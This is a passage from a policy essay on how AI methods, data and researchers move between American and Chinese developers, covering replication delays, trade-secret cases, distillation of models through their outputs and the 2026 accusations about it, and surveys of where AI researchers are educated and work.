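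DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, so nobody can know how long the academics would have needed to work out the rest of the method.

### Three stages of delay

The delay before a follower has a method can be divided into three parts:

delay = time to learn that it works + time to find out how + time to train.

| Stage | Reasoning models (DeepSeek) | Protein structures (RoseTTAFold) | What secrecy can do |
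|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that it works | Ended with o1's announcement at the latest | Ended with the competition results at the latest | Lengthen it, if the leader hides the results |
| Finding out how | At most about four months | At most about six months | Lengthen it, if the leader hides the method |
| Training | 12 days, starting from V3 | Four weeks | Very little |

The upper limits for the second stage are the time left after subtracting training time, and they include testing and writing up the results. DeepSeek also began working on reinforcement learning long before o1, so it finished part of the second stage before the first had ended.

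**Learning that it works.** This stage ends for all rivals when the leader releases a product. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile. Once one company has succeeded, others know the goal is within reach and put more people to work on it. A leader can prolong this stage only by keeping the model to itself and giving up the revenue from selling it. A method that only makes training cheaper is easier to conceal, since customers see the finished model but not what it cost to train.

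Rivals take longer to work out how a leader achieved a result when the leader hides its training method and its model's chains of thought. A shortage of chips also slows them, because they find out what works by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI would need fewer experiments if copying gave them complete recipes. Leaders also benefit from hiding their failed experiments, because rivals who don't know about them may repeat them.

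Training time depends on compute and on how much of its existing model the follower can reuse. The final reasoning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours on 512 chips. If the method had required a new base model, DeepSeek would have had to repeat V3's initial training, which took about 55 days on 2,048 chips. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new run, during which the leader keeps improving its own models.

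The time rivals take to reproduce a leader's hidden method depends almost entirely on secrecy if the method takes four months to work out and two weeks to train, but almost entirely on compute if it takes two weeks to work out and three months to train.

### Chinese methods in American laboratories

GRPO also spread from China to the US. In February 2025 Meta's researchers used it in SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the resulting model solved 41 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, the best result for a medium-sized model.

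Meta's work appeared a year after DeepSeek published GRPO but only about five weeks after R1, though the researchers may have started before R1 came out. The second Chinese contribution was R1's recipe as a whole. AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

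Rivals knew that o1's method worked but not how it worked. They had a full description of GRPO for almost a year, but little evidence that it could produce a leading model. A published method can therefore go unused until somebody demonstrates its value at scale.

Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because developers with more compute can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their weights. When leaders copy followers in this way, followers can gain less by innovating.

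### Trade secrets in court

Theft could shorten the second stage, but court cases provide little evidence of how much time it saves. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, he had secretly become involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded.

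The verdict doesn't establish that any Chinese developer made progress with the files. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but they don't have to show that it did. Chip designs would be of limited use to a company without access to an advanced foundry. Software for managing large clusters could be more useful, because a developer might adapt its ideas to other chips.

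American companies also accuse one another of taking secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its employees to obtain source code and information about running data centers. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees without adequately alleging that OpenAI had encouraged it or used the secrets. The ruling did not settle whether the material helped OpenAI.

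### Limits on publication

Laboratories have also become more careful about what they publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. An embargo protects a method only until rivals work it out themselves. DeepSeek needed at most four months after o1's announcement to work out a similar method, so a six-month embargo on such a method would have lasted longer than it was useful. An embargo could protect a method for longer if outsiders had no reason to look for it.

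Some companies have also withheld models they might once have released openly. According to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and by April 2026 it planned to release open versions of its next models only "eventually". Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. Baidu moved in the opposite direction after R1's release and released ERNIE 4.5 openly. Keeping the weights closed hides a model's architecture and prevents others from modifying the model, but customers can still study its answers.

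### Methods that stayed secret

A list of reproduced methods leaves out those that rivals never reproduced, so its average delay is too short. Suppose a leader discovers ten methods, and rivals reproduce three of them after four, seven and ten months. The average delay on the list is seven months, but if the other seven methods are still secret after two years, the typical method has lasted more than two years.

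The bias probably favors famous methods. Rivals could see o1's scores and test the model themselves, and DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in a competition. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company has found a better way to filter data or to use small experiments to predict which large runs will succeed. Even if rivals discover the same technique, they may keep it secret too, in which case neither discovery becomes public.

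The evidence for methods that rivals tried and failed to match is indirect. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, o1 for just over three months, and the typical leader since early 2024 for about seven weeks. GPT-4's long lead could have come from a well-kept secret or from a large advantage in compute. The shorter leads don't reliably measure how fast rivals copy methods either, because a lead also ends when a company overtakes its own model.

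In early 2025 Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's V3 with models from the leading American companies and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency. The gap could come from a few important secrets, many small ones or an earlier start, in which case DeepSeek could have been discovering the same methods independently six months later. The delays of four months for reasoning models and seven months for AlphaFold 2 show how quickly capable rivals can reproduce a visible breakthrough, but a well-hidden method could take them much longer.

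## Copying a model through its outputs, and the data that stay private

A company can keep its methods and training data secret while selling access to the model they produced. Rivals can then train their own models on that model's answers, a practice called distillation. This gives them part of the leader's data and know-how without any documents leaking. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Researchers disagree about how much distillation helped those developers.

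### What a data lead consists of

Public text gives little advantage, because nearly every developer can collect it. DeepSeek was short of chips but had enough text to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favor of tighter controls on China, lists "plenty of data" among the strengths of Chinese laboratories. However, developers filter the same text differently and often keep their methods private.

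A data lead consists mainly of material that is not on the public web:

- Licensed text, such as a publisher's archive, is available to anyone who pays for it, unless the contract is exclusive.
- Expert-written examples show a model what good work looks like. A lawyer might draft a contract, for instance, or correct one that the model wrote.
- Training environments are tasks with a place to work and an automatic check, such as a faulty program and a set of tests that pass only after a repair.
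- Records of use show what customers ask for, accept and correct.

A follower can pay for much of this. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, preparing data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so Chinese suppliers will meet Chinese demand as American suppliers do in the United States.

Records of how people use a product are harder to buy because a company collects them from its own customers. Interconnected rates Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's videos at least as highly as Apple's or Google's data. But device data and videos can't replace records of programmers working with an AI assistant, and a small company such as Moonshot has fewer products that collect data. Still, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's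 conversations with American models.

Training environments may be the scarcest kind of data. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo 3 family of open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting good prompts is often the hardest part of the work, especially prompts with carefully designed environments.

### How distillation works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a weaker model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). At each position in a text, training reduces

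−Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60 percent, "nurse" 30 percent and "surgeon" 10 percent, the student learns about all three words at once.

A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally sees only the word it chose. Training on such answers reduces

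−log p_S(y),

where y is the token that the teacher wrote. The student would have to see many similar sentences to learn that "nurse" was also likely. With an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the full probabilities, so the leading Chinese models are technically easier to distill than the leading American ones.

A developer that distills a closed model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects prompts in the field it wants to improve.
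2. It has the teacher answer them, preferably with the reasoning written out.
3. It discards poor answers, for example those with the wrong final number.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
5. It improves the student further with reinforcement learning.

Suppose a leader pays 500 lawyers to write sample contracts and trains a model on them. A rival can ask the model for 100,000 contracts and train its own model on those. The rival obtains much of what the lawyers taught the first model for the price of the answers. It does not learn what instructions the leader gave the lawyers, how the leader filtered their work, or which earlier attempts failed.

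The follower also uses the leader's chips, because the teacher model runs in the leader's data centers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute and thinks it is far easier for a Chinese company than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He also suspects that Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation.

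### What students kept of R1 and o1

DeepSeek tested distillation on its own reasoning model, R1, by training four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples total around four billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V3's training data. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH is a set of competition problems.

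| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, R1 scores close to the maximum and the smallest student makes six times as many errors, although it seems to keep most of R1's ability. Guessing would score 25 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. R1 scores 46.5 points above that. The largest student keeps 80 percent of this margin, and the smallest keeps 19 percent.

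R1 also has about 21 times as many total parameters as its largest student. Having fewer parameters leaves the student less room to store facts, which may be why it lost more on science questions than on MATH.

The savings in compute also depend on the test. Epoch AI found that the distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary Qwen models to reach a given score on GPQA-Diamond, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a generally capable model.

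*O1 Replication Journey* reports a similar result with a closed teacher. An existing model trained on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained from o1 outscored o1-preview, the early version of o1, but on a single mathematics exam, the AIME.

Olmo 3 is better evidence about broad ability. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have reduced the training tokens in that case. That figure leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic data, which Lambert reports took millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, as well as cloud credits.

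OpenAI's "mini" models are another example. Based on their speed, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models are worse at recalling facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

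### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved from collecting chains of thought to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

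Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. That alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and would have averaged some 640,000 exchanges a day.

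| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

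Anthropic said it had identified the first three companies with high confidence from network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its product schedule, and MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published a paraphrased prompt but no logs that outsiders could check. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report from October 2026, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts.

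The US government made its own accusation in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of buying servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using similar ones in Thailand. If the chip allegation is true, extra compute could explain part of Kimi K3's performance.

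A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and outside experts who pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but it might be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, since DeepSeek's reasoning runs for R1 took 12 days. Lambert still thinks, given the timing, that Fable probably contributed nothing.

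Some evidence came from Kimi K3's own answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that a significant share of them identified the model as Claude. Lambert attributes such answers to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning, but Claude conversations on the public web could have a similar effect. Neither explanation establishes which version of Claude was the source or how much Moonshot gained.

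On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are StepFun, Z.ai and the four companies in the table. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. But its list of the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later versions, such as V3.2, though the list also includes older models such as GPT-4o.

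China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims the next day. It said they had no basis in evidence or law and that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that the ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Such cases show that data also pass from China to the US, but they don't address Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts.

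### How much data the exchanges could contain

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot for fine-tuning, since the Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion. But it is at most 3 percent of the data used in V3's initial training, so it could improve a finished base model but not replace the work of building one. The same assumption gives 290 billion to 720 billion tokens for Alibaba.

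DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to between 1.5 billion and four billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on V4. Yet a similar amount of text was enough to turn Qwen models into capable reasoners, and the o1 imitators used far fewer examples. The difference is that those students had much to learn from their teachers, while DeepSeek already had R1 and its own reinforcement learning. The value of the data depends on how far behind the student is in a given skill, so it can't be judged from the number of exchanges alone.

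### How much of a compute gap distillation can offset

An Epoch AI author guesses, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold but less than tenfold. If effective compute grows 15-fold per year, a twofold reduction shortens the lag by about three months, a threefold reduction by five months and a fivefold reduction by seven. If distillation gives a threefold reduction, a developer now seven months behind would be about a year behind without it.

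The true effect on the leading Chinese models is probably smaller. The largest savings were measured in small student models on narrow tests, whereas Kimi K3 and V4 are large models that need broad ability. Leading developers also distill their own models, so they get some of the same benefit. Fine-tuning now contributes a smaller share of a model's final performance than it did before developers expanded reinforcement learning.

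In reinforcement learning, a student has to learn from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute. The teacher can still supply tasks or grade the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts this had a substantial effect, because such grading is unreliable and strong models are too expensive to use for it at scale.

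Several other researchers also think the American accusations overstate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from leading models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent and didn't fully explain China's progress. He pointed to Chinese research on attention mechanisms that need less computation and on storing models' numbers less precisely.

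The lag has stayed at roughly four to eight months since late 2025, when most of the alleged distillation took place, but that doesn't show how much distillation helped. It could have had little effect, or it could have offset a growing shortage of chips. To tell which, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the teacher model's answers, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison for a leading model.

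### Why a follower can approach the leader but not pass it

A follower can copy only abilities that the leader has already built and made available. The shortest possible lag through distillation is therefore

leader's release delay + time to collect answers + time to train.

If a leader releases a model two months after finishing it, and a follower needs one month to collect answers and two to train on them, the follower finishes its model five months after the leader finished the original. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that collection can begin almost immediately after a release, but the other delays remain, and the leader keeps working on its next model in the meantime.

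The copy can also perform worse than its teacher. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed closer to the older GPT-5.2 in CAISI's tests. Z.ai may have collected the data too late for GLM-5.2, but if it did use them, they were not enough for the model to match its teachers.

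A model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes surpass it. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, and attributes much of that to Anthropic's distillation of Opus. A Chinese developer could likewise surpass an American model by combining that model's answers with better data and the developer's own reinforcement learning. But to pass the leader's newest model, the developer would need advances that the leader had not yet made, which it couldn't get from copied answers.

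### What restricted access changes

Leaders can keep their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. Followers then can't train on that model's outputs in the skills where it is ahead. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models have a large lead. A follower could use a leading model's solutions for its first round of fine-tuning. Without them, it would have to produce its own or pay physicists to write them.

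Restrictions would do less in established fields. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teacher models. Developers can also learn from open-weight models, which they can use without an account with an American company. According to Interconnected, a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

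Followers can still train a model effectively on the outputs of an older one, so withholding only the newest model leaves them with plenty to copy. To stop distillation, a leader would have to restrict several generations of models and give up the revenue from selling access to them. Lambert doubts that any leading company will do so soon.

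## Surveys of where researchers train, work and move

Researchers who change employers can explain how they built a model, and little of this can be learned from the model's answers. Their future discoveries matter too. Chinese universities now educate more than half of the researchers who publish at the field's leading conference, and most of them work in China. Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the US have stayed there.

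### How analysts count researchers

Most talent counts start with researchers who have papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, established this approach. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that staff drew a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. They recorded where each author had gone to college and graduate school and now worked. The margin of error was seven percentage points.

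MacroPolo treated the country where a person earned their undergraduate degree as their country of origin. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California therefore counts as American. The main count assigns people to the country where they work, so a Tencent employee in the US adds to the American total. MacroPolo separately recorded the employer's home country, which is a better measure of a lead held by a country's firms.

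Other sources have different weaknesses. A laboratory's author lists better identify the people who build leading models, but they often include support staff. Publication databases cover whole careers but can mix up researchers who share a name. Visa and doctoral records can show whether foreign students stay, but not what they work on afterwards.

Broader counts favor China more. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the US, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). That is a ratio of 3.6 to one, compared with about 1.2 to one in the newest NeurIPS counts. Part of the reason is that 47 percent of the Chinese researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West, as The Economist reports.

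### China's lead in conference authors

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of authors who had gone to college in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) extended the comparison to the 2025 conference. The Economist also studied that conference, using MacroPolo's method on a random sample of 600 papers.

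| Conference | Source | Authors studied | College in China | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 3,153 | 46% | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 34% | 41% |
| 2025 | The Economist | Almost 4,000 | 51% | 32% | 37% |

The Economist's last two figures refer to American and Chinese organizations. China is ahead in both the Economist's count and the Carnegie Endowment's. Carnegie's sample is larger but covers only the 40 percent of authors whose education and jobs Carnegie could trace, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

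Two changes produced China's gain. Chinese universities educated more of the authors, and more of those authors worked in China. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that 1,460 of the authors traced for 2022 and 5,903 of those traced for 2025 had gone to college in China. The share of them working there rose from 57 to 69 percent. Chinese-educated researchers working in China therefore made up

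0.463 × 0.57 ≈ 26 percent

of all authors in 2022 and

0.574 × 0.69 ≈ 40 percent

in 2025. If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the second figure would have been 33 percent, so each change accounts for about half of the increase.

The American share fell even though the number of researchers in the US grew. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. If the authors whom the Carnegie Endowment traced are typical, the number working in the US roughly doubled, from 4,500 to 8,800, while the number working in China quadrupled, from 2,600 to 10,400.

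Conference authors are a poor sample of the people who carry out very large training runs. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many leading American researchers work for secretive companies. It also found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution. By comparison, about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree. The GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff, which may explain part of the gap. A leaked staff list from Meta's superintelligence laboratory described half the researchers as being from China. Laboratories evidently differ a lot, so a national count of conference authors doesn't show who works in each.

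### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek names the contributors to its papers, so outsiders can study the staff of at least one leading Chinese developer. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers 223 people credited in five papers, from DeepSeek's first language model to R1. The study found 211 of them in OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, and career records for 201. An update by the same researchers, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

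| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Contributors | 223 | 356 |
| Contributors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
| Entire career in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Most of the American connections were brief. Of the 49 people in the first study, 31 had an American affiliation for one year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more. Only 15 contributors still had one in 2025. People with American experience had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all contributors.

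Zegart and Johnston also looked at the 31 people who had contributed to all five papers. Among the 28 with known careers, half had worked or studied outside China and eight had been in the US. In the update, 70 percent of contributors with international careers had ended up in China, and people who had stayed longer in the US were no more likely to remain there. But only 13 people had spent five years or more in the US, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

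Some of the American connections are probably errors. The first study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a fuel cell maker, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. OpenAlex may have combined the records of researchers who share a name. Such errors would mostly exaggerate foreign experience, though the database would also miss anyone who studied abroad without publishing. The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. This is compatible with the study, since a visiting student can have a foreign affiliation without earning a degree. The lists also include people who are not researchers, and about a quarter of the people credited on V3 worked in data annotation, business or compliance.

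Researchers who spend their careers in China can still have contact with American companies. For example, Kaiming He and his colleagues developed ResNet, a network design that influenced most later AI systems, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

Even so, the DeepSeek study is evidence against the claim that American methods reach China mainly through staff moves. Google is the only leading AI developer on the list of American institutions, and only one contributor had worked there. Most of the other institutions are universities, which publish much of their research anyway. DeepSeek probably learned more from papers, American products and its own experiments than from former employees of its rivals.

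Pilz and colleagues argued that improvements spread between companies in general mainly through employees who switch jobs. This is more plausible for two firms in San Francisco than for firms in different countries, because changing jobs within the city doesn't require a visa. DeepSeek is also only one company, and other companies have recruited senior people from American laboratories.

### How many Chinese researchers stay in the United States

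In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed the same researchers for six years to see how many moved. Conference counts can't show this, because each conference has different authors. The study started with the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had gone to college in China and were working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

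That is an annual loss of

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 2.3 percent.

If people kept leaving at this rate, half the group would be gone after about 30 years. Because the study covered only 100 people, the half-life could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 50 years, but even 18 years is far longer than the useful life of a chip. Similarly, in an earlier CSET study, 91 percent of Chinese students who earned an AI doctorate in the US were still there five years after graduation.

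The ten who went to China were influential for such a small group. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior positions at technology companies and two founded startups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Three years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the Chinese lag to a little over four months. A country can therefore lose ground even when few researchers leave, depending on who they are.

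The 2019 group had already built careers in the US, and younger researchers may be less attached to it. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. ICAS cites a survey in which students were split about evenly between planning to stay in the US and planning to return to China. A decade earlier, 87 percent stayed. But some of the students surveyed may change their plans when they get a job offer.

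### Pay, visas and exit bans

Senior researchers seem to be leaving the US for China in greater numbers. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) reports that recruiters counted more than 30 high-level researchers who made the move in the 12 months to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. Wu Yonghui, who had helped develop Gemini at Google, left to lead AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Unlike most of DeepSeek's contributors, both had worked at leading American developers and could have learned methods that those companies never published.

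Recruiters have an interest in making the trend sound strong. The flow in the other direction has been much larger. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the US for every researcher in China who had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, but few foreigners have come. Of the authors the Carnegie Endowment found working in China, 97 percent had gone to college there.

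Chinese companies can now compete on pay. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes a Beijing recruiter, Allen Sun, who flew to California when Meta announced layoffs in April 2026. Some of his clients let him promise salaries that matched or exceeded what people earned in Silicon Valley, and living costs in China are lower. Damien Ma of Carnegie China also says pay in the two countries is fairly close. Pay may differ at the very top, since Meta offered some researchers packages worth $100 million in 2025.

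American immigration policy mostly affects people who have not yet arrived. The US restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions involved in China's combined military and civilian technology programs. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' connections to Chinese institutions. At Tsinghua, the leading source of NeurIPS authors, the share of engineers applying to American institutions fell from 50 percent before 2020 to 20 percent in 2026, according to InfoCom.

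InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes Chinese rules that let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years. The rules apply to people who break export controls in ways that threaten China's industrial or technological security, not to AI researchers in general. They could still discourage researchers from taking jobs abroad if it is unclear which knowledge the controls cover.

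A broader ban would keep skilled people in China but reduce the visits and foreign jobs through which they learn. Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, calls the traditional pattern of movement "brain circulation" because people carried skills and contacts in both directions.

### Three effects of one move

When a researcher moves from an American laboratory to a Chinese one, the US loses a worker, China gains one, and the researcher takes their knowledge along. Each effect can also occur alone. If the researcher retires instead, the US loses a worker but China gains nothing. If a Tsinghua graduate takes a job in Beijing instead of going abroad, China gains a worker the US never had. If an American engineer explains a method to a Chinese colleague at a conference, knowledge spreads without anyone changing jobs.

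Only the transfer of knowledge resembles a leak, because labor is rival and knowledge is not. Suppose American developers employ 1,000 researchers, Chinese developers employ 500, and 30 people move from the US to China. The American advantage in labor falls from 2 to

970 / 530 ≈ 1.83,

and the US can restore it by hiring more people. Now suppose the 30 also bring a method that makes computing power 20 percent more productive. Every Chinese developer that learns the method gets 20 percent more out of all its chips. Hiring the 30 people back would not take the method away.

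The tenth person to leave a team for a new laboratory brings as much labor as the first, but probably little written knowledge that the first nine didn't bring. Later arrivals may still add tacit skill, because the laboratory may need several people who have practiced different parts of the work. Knowledge of specific methods also goes out of date within a few years.

Most researchers in China did not arrive through such a move. The Economist's figures put an upper limit on the share who studied abroad and returned. Of authors who went to college in China, 68 percent work there, while the figure is 28 percent for those who also have a foreign graduate degree. Suppose that everyone without a foreign degree works in China, and let x be the share with one. Then

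(1 − x) + 0.28x = 0.68,

which gives x ≈ 0.44. Returnees would be 0.28 × 0.44, or about 12 percent, of all Chinese-educated authors and 18 percent of those working in China. The true share is lower if some people without foreign degrees have left the country. The calculation omits people who worked abroad without studying there, but it suggests that China's growth in researchers came mainly from its own universities.

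The US can therefore do little about this growth by guarding its laboratories. Secrecy agreements and prosecutions for theft can limit what people take with them when they leave, but they don't affect someone who has never worked in the US. Visa restrictions may increase China's labor supply by keeping graduates at home, although they also prevent those graduates from learning American methods in person and taking them back to China.

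### Why a training system outlasts a team

A team's advantage fades even if nobody leaves, because the rest of the field grows. The number of NeurIPS authors increased 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2025, or by about 39 percent per year. A group that kept all its members but added nobody would see its share of the authors halve in

log 2 / log 1.39 ≈ 2.1 years.

That is much faster than the 30-year half-life from departures alone. The growth of one conference exaggerates the growth in highly skilled people, but even at slower growth rates, a country has to keep adding researchers to maintain its share.

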